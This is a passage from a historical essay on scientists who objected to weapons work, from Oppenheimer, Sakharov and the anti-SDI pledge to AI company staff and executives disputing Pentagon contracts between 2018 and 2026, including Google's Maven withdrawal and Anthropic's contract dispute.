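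The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Both governments had started high-priority programs at about the same time, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet bomb. The committee had never relied on preventing one, because its main claim was that the United States would be safe without the Super.

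The technical part of the objection no longer held after 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer later testified that the new program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

### Oppenheimer's hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Communist associations that officials had known about for years, but one was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

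At the 1954 hearing, the commission's lawyer questioned Oppenheimer closely about advice that the government had requested. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear that its opposition was not unqualified and permanent. The lawyer then read him the sentence about never producing the bomb, and Oppenheimer conceded that it expressed opposition to the whole program, not only to a crash effort.

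The hearing board voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed by four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The commission's majority cited his character and associations and denied that his advice on the bomb was a reason. That denial is hard to accept in full, because the advice was in the charges and took up much of the hearing. *The Early Years of Condensed Matter Physics at Illinois* recounts that thirty-eight Illinois faculty members warned the commission that "scientists of ability and integrity" would hesitate to advise a government that punished unpopular views.

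Oppenheimer kept his main job after the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance in 1954, because his employer was the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, not the government. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, finding that the commission had broken its own rules.

### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

In the 1980s scientists at Livermore were trying to build an X-ray laser, which would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy missiles. The laser was central to President Reagan's missile defense plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, promoted the laser in letters to senior officials. In 1983 he told Reagan's science adviser that it was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that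 one device the size of an executive desk could shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons design work, drafted letters to correct both claims. He called the desk-sized weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and he didn't. Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985 but stayed at Livermore. In the Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he alleged that Batzel had then downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no visible assignments.

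The dispute stayed internal for two more years. Woodruff filed a grievance in April 1987 with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and somebody mailed a copy to a scientists' group opposed to SDI. The group released it in October, along with a memo in which a university official suggested handling the complaint so that it "wouldn't sell" on the television program *60 Minutes*. Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate", but it led Representative George Brown to ask the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate the claims.

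GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) confirmed that Batzel was the reason Woodruff had not sent his letters, but it also weakened Woodruff's case. Woodruff had briefed Nitze in person for about two hours and had met the science adviser. He had objected when Teller wrote that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, but weeks later he himself described two of the three as in "excellent quantitative agreement". Livermore scientists who knew the program disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

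Woodruff had a stronger case about the desk-sized weapon. The concept had not been tried in a nuclear test when Teller described it to Nitze, and Batzel told a House committee in February 1986 that no data supported it. The Scientist (1989) reported that a congressman called GAO's report biased and demanded that GAO retract it, but GAO refused.

Outsiders could not settle the argument. Woodruff told the Los Angeles Times that the public would never know which claims he meant, because the information was "legitimately classified". The laser faced budget cuts by 1988 and never became a weapon, but Woodruff was one of several sources of doubt about it. GAO (1986) had already told members of Congress that the program had many unresolved issues and that Livermore's scientists questioned some of the data.

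Energy Secretary John Herrington sided with Teller. The Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* quotes him as wanting such disputes "fought out inside the lab", where Woodruff had already lost his. By then Woodruff had a more senior job leading Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, but he said people were subtly keeping information from him.

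### A resignation and a pledge

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had much less to lose by resigning. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a panel on the software that would coordinate the missile shield. He resigned on 28 June and gave his reasons in eight short essays, which he then published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that nobody could specify in advance exactly what the software had to do, because the enemy would choose the conditions of the attack. Programmers normally find remaining errors through realistic testing and use, but the first realistic test of this system would be a nuclear war. He concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody would have good reason to trust it.

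Parnas had security clearances, but his argument didn't rely on classified information, so any programmer could judge it. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported his resignation within weeks. A file list in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985* shows that his letter and essays had reached the White House by that September. Resigning cost him a fee of $1,000 a day, but he kept his professorship.

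The panel continued without Parnas. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), concluded that the software was feasible. But the panel conceded part of the difficulty by calling for a less centralized design that would make the programming manageable. Parnas didn't think a looser design would make the software trustworthy.

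Other academics refused SDI money before anyone offered it. In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the American Physical Society's copy of the text. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed when *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* appeared. In 1988 the magazine Science for the People, which opposed SDI, counted more than 7,000 signers in the United States, including 57 percent of the faculty at the 20 top-rated physics departments.

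Staff at government and industrial laboratories mostly could not join them. *Physics Today* explained that they had little control over their funding sources, so signing might have amounted to a promise to resign. Instead, more than 2,100 current and former laboratory scientists signed *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked for limits on SDI but did not commit them to refusing any work. Academics faced a milder risk. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators that he did not want research money going to outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic science.

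SDI officials gave conflicting accounts of the pledge's effect. The SDI office told Science for the People that the pledge had had "absolutely no impact". One of its officials, James Ionson, maintained that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. But General James Abrahamson, who ran the program, had admitted in 1986 that the campaign was having "a lot of impact" and that he wanted many of the signers on his side.

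The pledge probably deprived SDI of little labor. About 3,000 researchers had asked about SDI funding in the first months, and very little of the work was the basic research that most academic physicists did. The pledge's political effect was larger. Congress tried to cut $2 billion from Reagan's $5.7 billion request for 1988, and congressional aides said that the series of warnings from scientists had influenced members. The aides could not separate the pledge's influence from that of other warnings, such as a 1987 American Physical Society study that found it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether beam weapons could work.

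### Doyle's article

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years when it dismissed him in 2014. In his spare time he had written an article in which he called nuclear deterrence a myth and argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. He submitted it for security review although the rules did not require him to, and the laboratory cleared it on 29 January 2013. The London journal *Survival* published it days later.

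A staff member of the House Armed Services Committee then raised concerns about the published article, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014). The laboratory's chief classification officer overruled three trained reviewers and declared that the article contained secrets. Security staff searched Doyle's home computer, and the laboratory docked his pay, suspended his main clearance for a month and withdrew his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. The laboratory dismissed him on 8 July 2014, a day after the Center asked the government about the dispute, and said the dismissal was part of a series of layoffs.

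Officials never asked *Survival* to withdraw the article, so anyone could read it, but Doyle felt unable to name it in interviews.

The evidence that the laboratory was punishing Doyle for his opinions is strong but not conclusive. He said that a manager had told him in 2010 that reviewers would check future articles for "message and political content". But the classification offices of the Energy and State departments agreed that the article contained classified information, and government officials had long disagreed about whether such material should be secret. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015) found that the classification officer had failed to give staff the guidance they needed. It described a published article that the officer had classified after two analysts cleared it, and sources told the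 Center for Public Integrity that the inquiry had covered Doyle's article. Confusion could therefore explain the classification, but it does not explain the dismissal 17 months later.

Doyle's whistleblower complaint failed two weeks before he lost his job. An Energy Department official ruled in *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2014) that "a debatable assertion" about misapplied guidance did not reveal a substantial violation of a law or rule. His article had even less protection, because in it he disagreed with national policy rather than reporting misconduct to an official. His lawyer said he also could not contest losing his access to intelligence, because the laboratory had stopped sponsoring it without formally revoking it. Even a formal revocation would have been hard to fight in court after the *Egan* ruling.

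The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported that, after the dismissal, the official in charge of nuclear security asked the inspector general to investigate whether the article had caused it. Nearly a year later, in *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, Doyle (2015) was still reminding the energy secretary of the promised investigation. *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2015) reports that the contractor running Los Alamos had just asked the Department of Energy to dismiss his second complaint. By then Doyle was working with Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

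### Kapitsa and Stalin

Soviet leaders sometimes listened to their weapons scientists too. In August 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists, joined the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb, headed by Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. That autumn Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. He also opposed copying the American bomb because he thought Soviet scientists could find a cheaper way, and he asked to leave the project.

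Stalin released Kapitsa in December. In August 1946 the government took away the institute Kapitsa had founded, officially because of failures in his work on oxygen production. He spent years doing experiments at his country house and got the institute back only in 1955, after Stalin had died and the new leaders had executed Beria.

Kapitsa's letters are mainly about management, strategy and the respect officials owed scientists, though later admirers described him as a moral opponent of the bomb. He had nowhere else to go because the Soviet government had refused in 1934 to let him return to his laboratory in Cambridge. The public knew nothing of the dispute. The Soviet Union copied the American design and tested it in 1949.

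### Sakharov and the test ban

Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked at Arzamas-16 from 1950 to 1968. He came to object to atmospheric nuclear tests because of the fallout. In a 1958 article he estimated that each megaton (the explosive power of a million tons of TNT) would eventually kill about 10,000 people through radiation. Soviet officials let him publish the article because it suited their campaign against American testing.

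Soviet leaders were less receptive when Andrei Sakharov objected to Soviet tests. In 1958 he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear program, to ask Nikita Khrushchev not to resume them, but Khrushchev refused. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note at a meeting of leaders and weapons scientists, and Khrushchev told him in front of everyone to leave politics to the politicians. Tests resumed that September, and in October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever, which Sakharov had helped to design. In 1962 he tried to stop a test he considered a pointless duplicate and telephoned Khrushchev about it, but the test went ahead.

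Sakharov's one possible success was in promoting a partial test ban. Talks on a complete ban had stalled, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect underground explosions. In 1962 Viktor Adamsky, a colleague at Arzamas-16, suggested that the Soviet Union propose a ban on all tests except underground ones. Sakharov took the idea to Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, who later told him that there was interest at a high level. In July 1963 Khrushchev publicly accepted a ban of this kind, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

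The timing is evidence that Sakharov influenced Khrushchev, and so is Adamsky's account, which confirms that he and Sakharov made the proposal. But the idea was not new, since President Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the United States and Britain had presented a draft treaty of this type in August 1962. Khrushchev also had other reasons to change his mind, including the Cuban missile crisis, his quarrel with China and the large series of tests that his scientists had just completed. He does not credit Sakharov in any of his known papers, and Sakharov wrote only that his initiative may have helped.

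Sakharov probably made it a little easier for Soviet leaders to accept a partial test ban, a Western idea they had previously rejected, because he had built their bombs and had no interest in weakening the country. Whatever his influence, the 1963 treaty achieved his main aim by sharply reducing fallout. Weapons development continued through underground tests.

Sakharov's break with the program came after he made his views public. In 1967 he wrote privately to the leadership in favor of limiting missile defenses, but could not get permission to discuss it in the press. The next year he circulated an essay on peace and intellectual freedom, which the New York Times printed in July 1968, and officials barred him from secret work. He took a research post at a Moscow physics institute. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the government stripped him of his honors and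 exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He stayed there until Mikhail Gorbachev let him return in December 1986.

### Mirzayanov and al-Shahristani

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian state kept its weapons laboratories but no longer controlled all of the press. In September 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, revealed in a Moscow newspaper that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents while negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. Mirzayanov had worked for about 26 years at the institute that developed them, which had already dismissed him over an earlier article. Security officers arrested him that October on charges of revealing state secrets.

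Mirzayanov spent two short periods in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994. His lawyers had argued that Russia's new constitution barred the state from punishing people under unpublished rules, and Western scientists had campaigned for him. Another chemist, Vladimir Uglev, had threatened to publish the formulas if a court convicted him. Under Stalin, any of these acts could have sent more people to prison. Mirzayanov later emigrated to the United States.

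His disclosure had little visible effect on the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, did not list the agents by name. Its members added them only in 2019, after attackers used one, by then widely known as Novichok, against a former Russian spy in England.

Hussain al-Shahristani, chief scientific adviser to Iraq's atomic energy commission, refused in 1979 to work on nuclear weapons. Security agents arrested him that December and tortured him. Al-Shahristani has said that Saddam Hussein's half-brother visited him and offered to free him if he would work on a bomb. He refused and spent about 11 years in prison, mostly in solitary confinement, until he escaped during the 1991 Gulf War.

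Jafar Dhia Jafar, another senior nuclear scientist, protested against al-Shahristani's arrest, and the government detained him too. After about 20 months he agreed to do the weapons work that al-Shahristani had refused, and he became the program's scientific leader.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

Eighteen leading West German scientists refused in advance to work on nuclear weapons. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery and said that West Germany's army needed modern arms. Several of the scientists had already raised their concerns privately with Franz Josef Strauss, the defense minister. On 12 April the group, which included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, publicly declared that none of them would help to make, test or use atomic weapons in any way.

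Eighteen scientists signed the 1957 Göttingen Manifesto, which opposed nuclear weapons for West Germany. They held university and research-institute posts, and none needed the defense ministry's permission to keep working. German universities were public, so a state also paid many of their salaries. Their jobs protected them because the posts were secure and had nothing to do with weapons. Chancellor Adenauer first complained that they lacked the knowledge to judge such matters, but he met several of them within a week.

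The declaration helped turn German opinion against nuclear weapons, and it would have made recruiting physicists for a national bomb project very hard. But Science for the People overstated its effect when it later claimed that the declaration "completely killed the program". West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Adenauer still won an absolute majority in September 1957, and in March 1958 parliament approved nuclear-capable equipment for the army, although the United States kept control of the warheads. A secret plan to develop nuclear weapons with France and Italy ended when Charles de Gaulle withdrew France that year.

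### Ownership, dictatorship and effect

Oppenheimer in 1954 and Sakharov in 1968 received almost the same punishment. Each lost access to secret work but kept a research job elsewhere. Any government that owns a secret program controls who has access to it. But the Soviet system also let the government exile Sakharov without a trial when he continued to speak, while Oppenheimer stayed free to publish and travel. Woodruff and Doyle could also turn to legislators, reporters and auditors, although none of these restored what the two men had lost.

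Democracy did much less to make secret objections effective. Truman overruled the General Advisory Committee as firmly as Khrushchev overruled Sakharov, and in both cases the public could not read the argument. State control of information therefore seriously hinders objectors even where the government does not imprison them.

Most of the objectors who had some effect were not employees of the program. Parnas, the academics who signed the pledge and the Göttingen Eighteen could refuse without losing their livelihoods. The Americans among them also had a legislature that could cut the budget, and Woodruff got his investigation through a member of Congress. But legislators are not always allies, and Doyle's troubles seem to have started with a complaint from congressional staff.

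It also helped if other people could check the technical claim. Programmers could test Parnas's reasoning against their own experience, and scientists abroad could examine Sakharov's fallout estimates, but Woodruff's readers had to trust either him or Teller. Sakharov is the main exception among these cases because he had neither an outside job nor an independent legislature. He did have exceptional standing as a weapons designer, and he offered his leaders something they already had reasons to want.

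With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of having an easier target. A missile shield was easier to oppose than a working hydrogen bomb because many experts thought the shield could not work.

| Case | Did someone who could act hear it? | Cost to the objector | Could outsiders learn of it? | Did the work change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Yes, up to the president | Oppenheimer's clearance, in 1954 | Only in outline until the 1970s | No |
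| Woodruff, 1983–88 | Yes, but not in writing | His post; a demotion, by his account | After a leak, without the secret details | Perhaps, through budget cuts |
| Parnas, 1985 | Yes | A consulting fee | Yes, in full | Slightly, in the advice on design |
| Pledge against SDI money, 1985–88 | Yes, including Congress | Possible loss of funding | Yes | Probably, through smaller budgets |
| Doyle, 2013–14 | Yes | Pay, access and job | Yes | No |
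| Kapitsa, 1945 | Yes, Stalin | His institute, until 1955 | No | No |
| Sakharov, 1958–68 | Yes, Khrushchev | Secret work; exile from 1980 for wider dissent | Mostly not until 1968 | Perhaps, through the test ban |
| Mirzayanov, 1992 | Yes | Job, jail and prosecution | Yes | No clear sign of it |
| Al-Shahristani, 1979 | Yes | About 11 years in prison | Very little | No |
| Göttingen Eighteen, 1957 | Yes, Adenauer | Almost nothing | Yes | No national bomb, for several reasons |

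## Case records: AI company staff against military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Google's staff persuaded it to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but in 2026 it signed a much broader one over their objections. Google was a private company both times, so ownership can't explain the difference. Between those dates, Google laid off staff and restricted internal discussion, its rivals began selling AI to the military, and the government showed AI companies the possible consequences of refusing it.

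### Google gives up Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyze drone video with AI. The reporter Beatrice Nolan describes this analysis as part of the military's process for choosing targets (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Google supplied software that recognized objects in the footage, and many employees learned of the work only in early 2018. That April they sent Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, a letter arguing that the company should stay out of the business of war. About 4,000 employees, nearly 5 percent of the workforce, eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

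According to Bloomberg, a much smaller group, nine engineers in Google's cloud division, refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for more sensitive military contracts, but the refusal led managers to postpone it.

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms, although it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

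Maven was a fairly cheap contract for Google to give up. Managers told staff it was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed they hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. No official is known to have threatened to penalize Google for leaving.

Project Maven grew after Google left. Palantir took over, winning a $480 million Maven contract in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the next year. An American official told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The protest changed what Google was willing to do for several years, but there is no clear sign that Google's departure delayed Maven or slowed the military's use of AI.

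### Anthropic keeps two limits

At Anthropic, the refusal came from managers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and mostly undisputed account. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

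That fall, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" terms. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

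On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

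Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The law he cited defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

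Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. By that estimate, refusing would cost the company at least ten times the most its Pentagon agreement could have paid.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public. The Pentagon's entire written rationale was a four-page memo that officials completed after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close"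 to an agreement. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, gave officials more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the country was in an active military conflict. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

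On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Together the two rulings let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from military contracts but block Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

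On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

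### OpenAI signs, then revises

As Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, a joint letter with more than 1,000 signatures, they argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would accept its terms. In the delay model, such joint action can be worth more than separate protests at each firm.

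OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. In a statement the next day, *Our agreement with The Department of War*, OpenAI said it had asked officials to offer the same terms to all AI companies. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and maintained that its own contract protected them. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater".

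OpenAI soon faced dissent from employees and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. At least one senior employee, the robotics leader Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened parts of it. The company then announced new wording against intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that the contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

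The objectors won a change in the wording on surveillance, but the contract went ahead. Customers were leaving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the staff's objections contributed. A company that sells to the public can lose money when its employees' complaints reach the news, which gives employees leverage they would lack in a state project.

### Google signs too

Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before this dispute. In February 2025 it published new AI principles without the section on applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. The new principles rely on a general judgment about whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable harms.

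In April 2026, when news leaked that Google was close to a classified contract, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse it. Google signed the contract anyway. Beatrice Nolan reports that the military can now use Gemini on its classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract includes a statement that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

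Google also has no veto over particular uses. Bullock reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any safety setting that blocks something lawful officials want to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge, judged the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the contract because managers had never clearly announced it. Outsiders have also struggled to learn about such deals. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records on four AI companies that Biddle (2026) relied on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

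| | Google in 2018 | Google in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Recognizing objects in drone video | General-purpose AI on classified networks |
| Signatures | About 4,000, nearly 5% of staff | About 600, later about 1,000, or roughly 0.5% of staff |
| Known resignations over the contract | About a dozen | A few |
| Rivals' position | No common terms for the industry | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms |
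| Known threat from officials | None | The measures against Anthropic, as an example |
| Written limits afterward | A pledge against weapons work | Wording that does not bind the Pentagon |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed |

### Why Google's answer changed

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, thinks Google learned from that protest. She told Fortune that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees now find it harder to organize. Layoffs have also made them easier to intimidate. The DeepMind researcher added that companies need fewer people because of automation, which weakens any threat to leave.

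The rivals' contracts weakened the protesters' position because the military would have capable models whatever Google did, and because managers could present the terms as normal for the industry. Google could also argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, which was easy to believe after Anthropic's experience.

Google's change of direction began before the government pressure, so that pressure can't be the whole explanation. The company fired the 50 employees who had protested against its Israeli contract in 2024, and it removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before Hegseth's ultimatum. Its Pentagon contract was also weaker than the one OpenAI had obtained from the same officials after a public backlash, so Google could probably have obtained better terms. Most likely, Google's leaders already wanted military business, and the government's treatment of Anthropic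 gave them another reason to resist their staff.

Employees also have less to refuse when their company sells a general-purpose model. In 2018 they could object to a specific project with a known purpose, but in 2026 Google sold such a model for use on networks its own staff cannot see. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning may never learn whether the military used that improvement to choose a target.

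### Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the contract and has published a long account of the campaign. It gives only his side, and he is openly disappointed in several of the people he describes, but it explains in unusual detail how he looked for leverage.

In January 2026, after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis, Turner began a campaign to get Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He widened it when the Pentagon started pressing AI companies for unrestricted terms. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might give way to ten people it could not easily replace, or even to one. He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous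 weapons.

Turner organized a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and about 250 employees signed it. In March, after Turner approached him, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, breaking publicly with Google's silence on the dispute. The two had lunch on 17 March. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google signed the deal.

A few other senior people had indicated they would back Dean, but Turner designed the plan to need only Dean, because Google could break up a larger group by offering some members big retention bonuses. The rest would then doubt that quitting would achieve anything. This is a sensible answer to the collective action problem, but it makes the plan depend on one person's decision.

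Turner also sent Hassabis a proposal for binding contract terms, which Hassabis passed to policy staff. Turner said they had not given him an assessment by the time Google signed. He then resigned without another job lined up. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, independently argued against relying on personal trust in the company's leaders in his essay *Trust is not Governance*.

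Turner infers that Dean probably never threatened to leave, because a threat from someone so valuable should have produced at least one binding limit. That inference is uncertain because Dean may have pressed Pichai privately and failed, and Turner does not disclose what Dean told him at lunch. It therefore remains unclear whether one irreplaceable scientist could have stopped the contract. Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner reports that Pichai tried to keep him, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon deal.

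### Where objections still counted

The staff who supported Anthropic in court had some influence. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because protests in 2018 had made it drop Maven. The brief that Dean and others signed added to their worries, and a former official said that some in the administration feared Google might pull out again. The Pentagon still signed a contract with Google in April, and these worries may have made officials keener on terms that gave Google no say.

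The brief also helped Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. It warned that punishing the company would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand AI, and Lin's order cites it, with other briefs, to support her finding that the measures would discourage speech. Its 38 signers worked at major AI companies that compete with Anthropic, and they could not make their own employers refuse the Pentagon's terms.

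Google also stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract in 2026 after an internal ethics review. This shows that the company can still turn down a project close to weapons. It is weaker evidence that protest works, since the review could have reached the same result without any protest. Turner adds that such reviews can catch a contract for a particular weapon, but when Google sells Gemini for any lawful purpose, the reviewers don't know which uses to weigh.

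### Resignations and a union

Few people are known to have left Google over the classified contract. By the summer, Turner knew of only one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She came to object to Google's contracts with both the American and Israeli militaries. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and vacation days.

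In her farewell letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society on balance. She objected to what Google was already doing, unlike researchers who resigned over the risk of human extinction.

Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori could leave without fear of prosecution and could give their reasons publicly, which Joseph Rotblat could not do in 1944. Nothing suggests that their departures changed the contract. They left one at a time over several months, so Google never had to deal with many departures at once.

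DeepMind's staff in Britain voted in 2026 to unionize, hoping for more say over military work. The vote does not by itself oblige Google to negotiate. If Google declined to recognize the union, the union could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition when enough of the workforce supports it. Even then, the law would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The union could raise military contracts, but Google could refuse to discuss them. The union's main value may be that members can plan together outside the channels Google controls.

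### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's central argument was democratic. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In his view the law already limits what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto over military decisions. The argument applies at least as strongly to employees, because voters can't choose or remove Google's engineers either.

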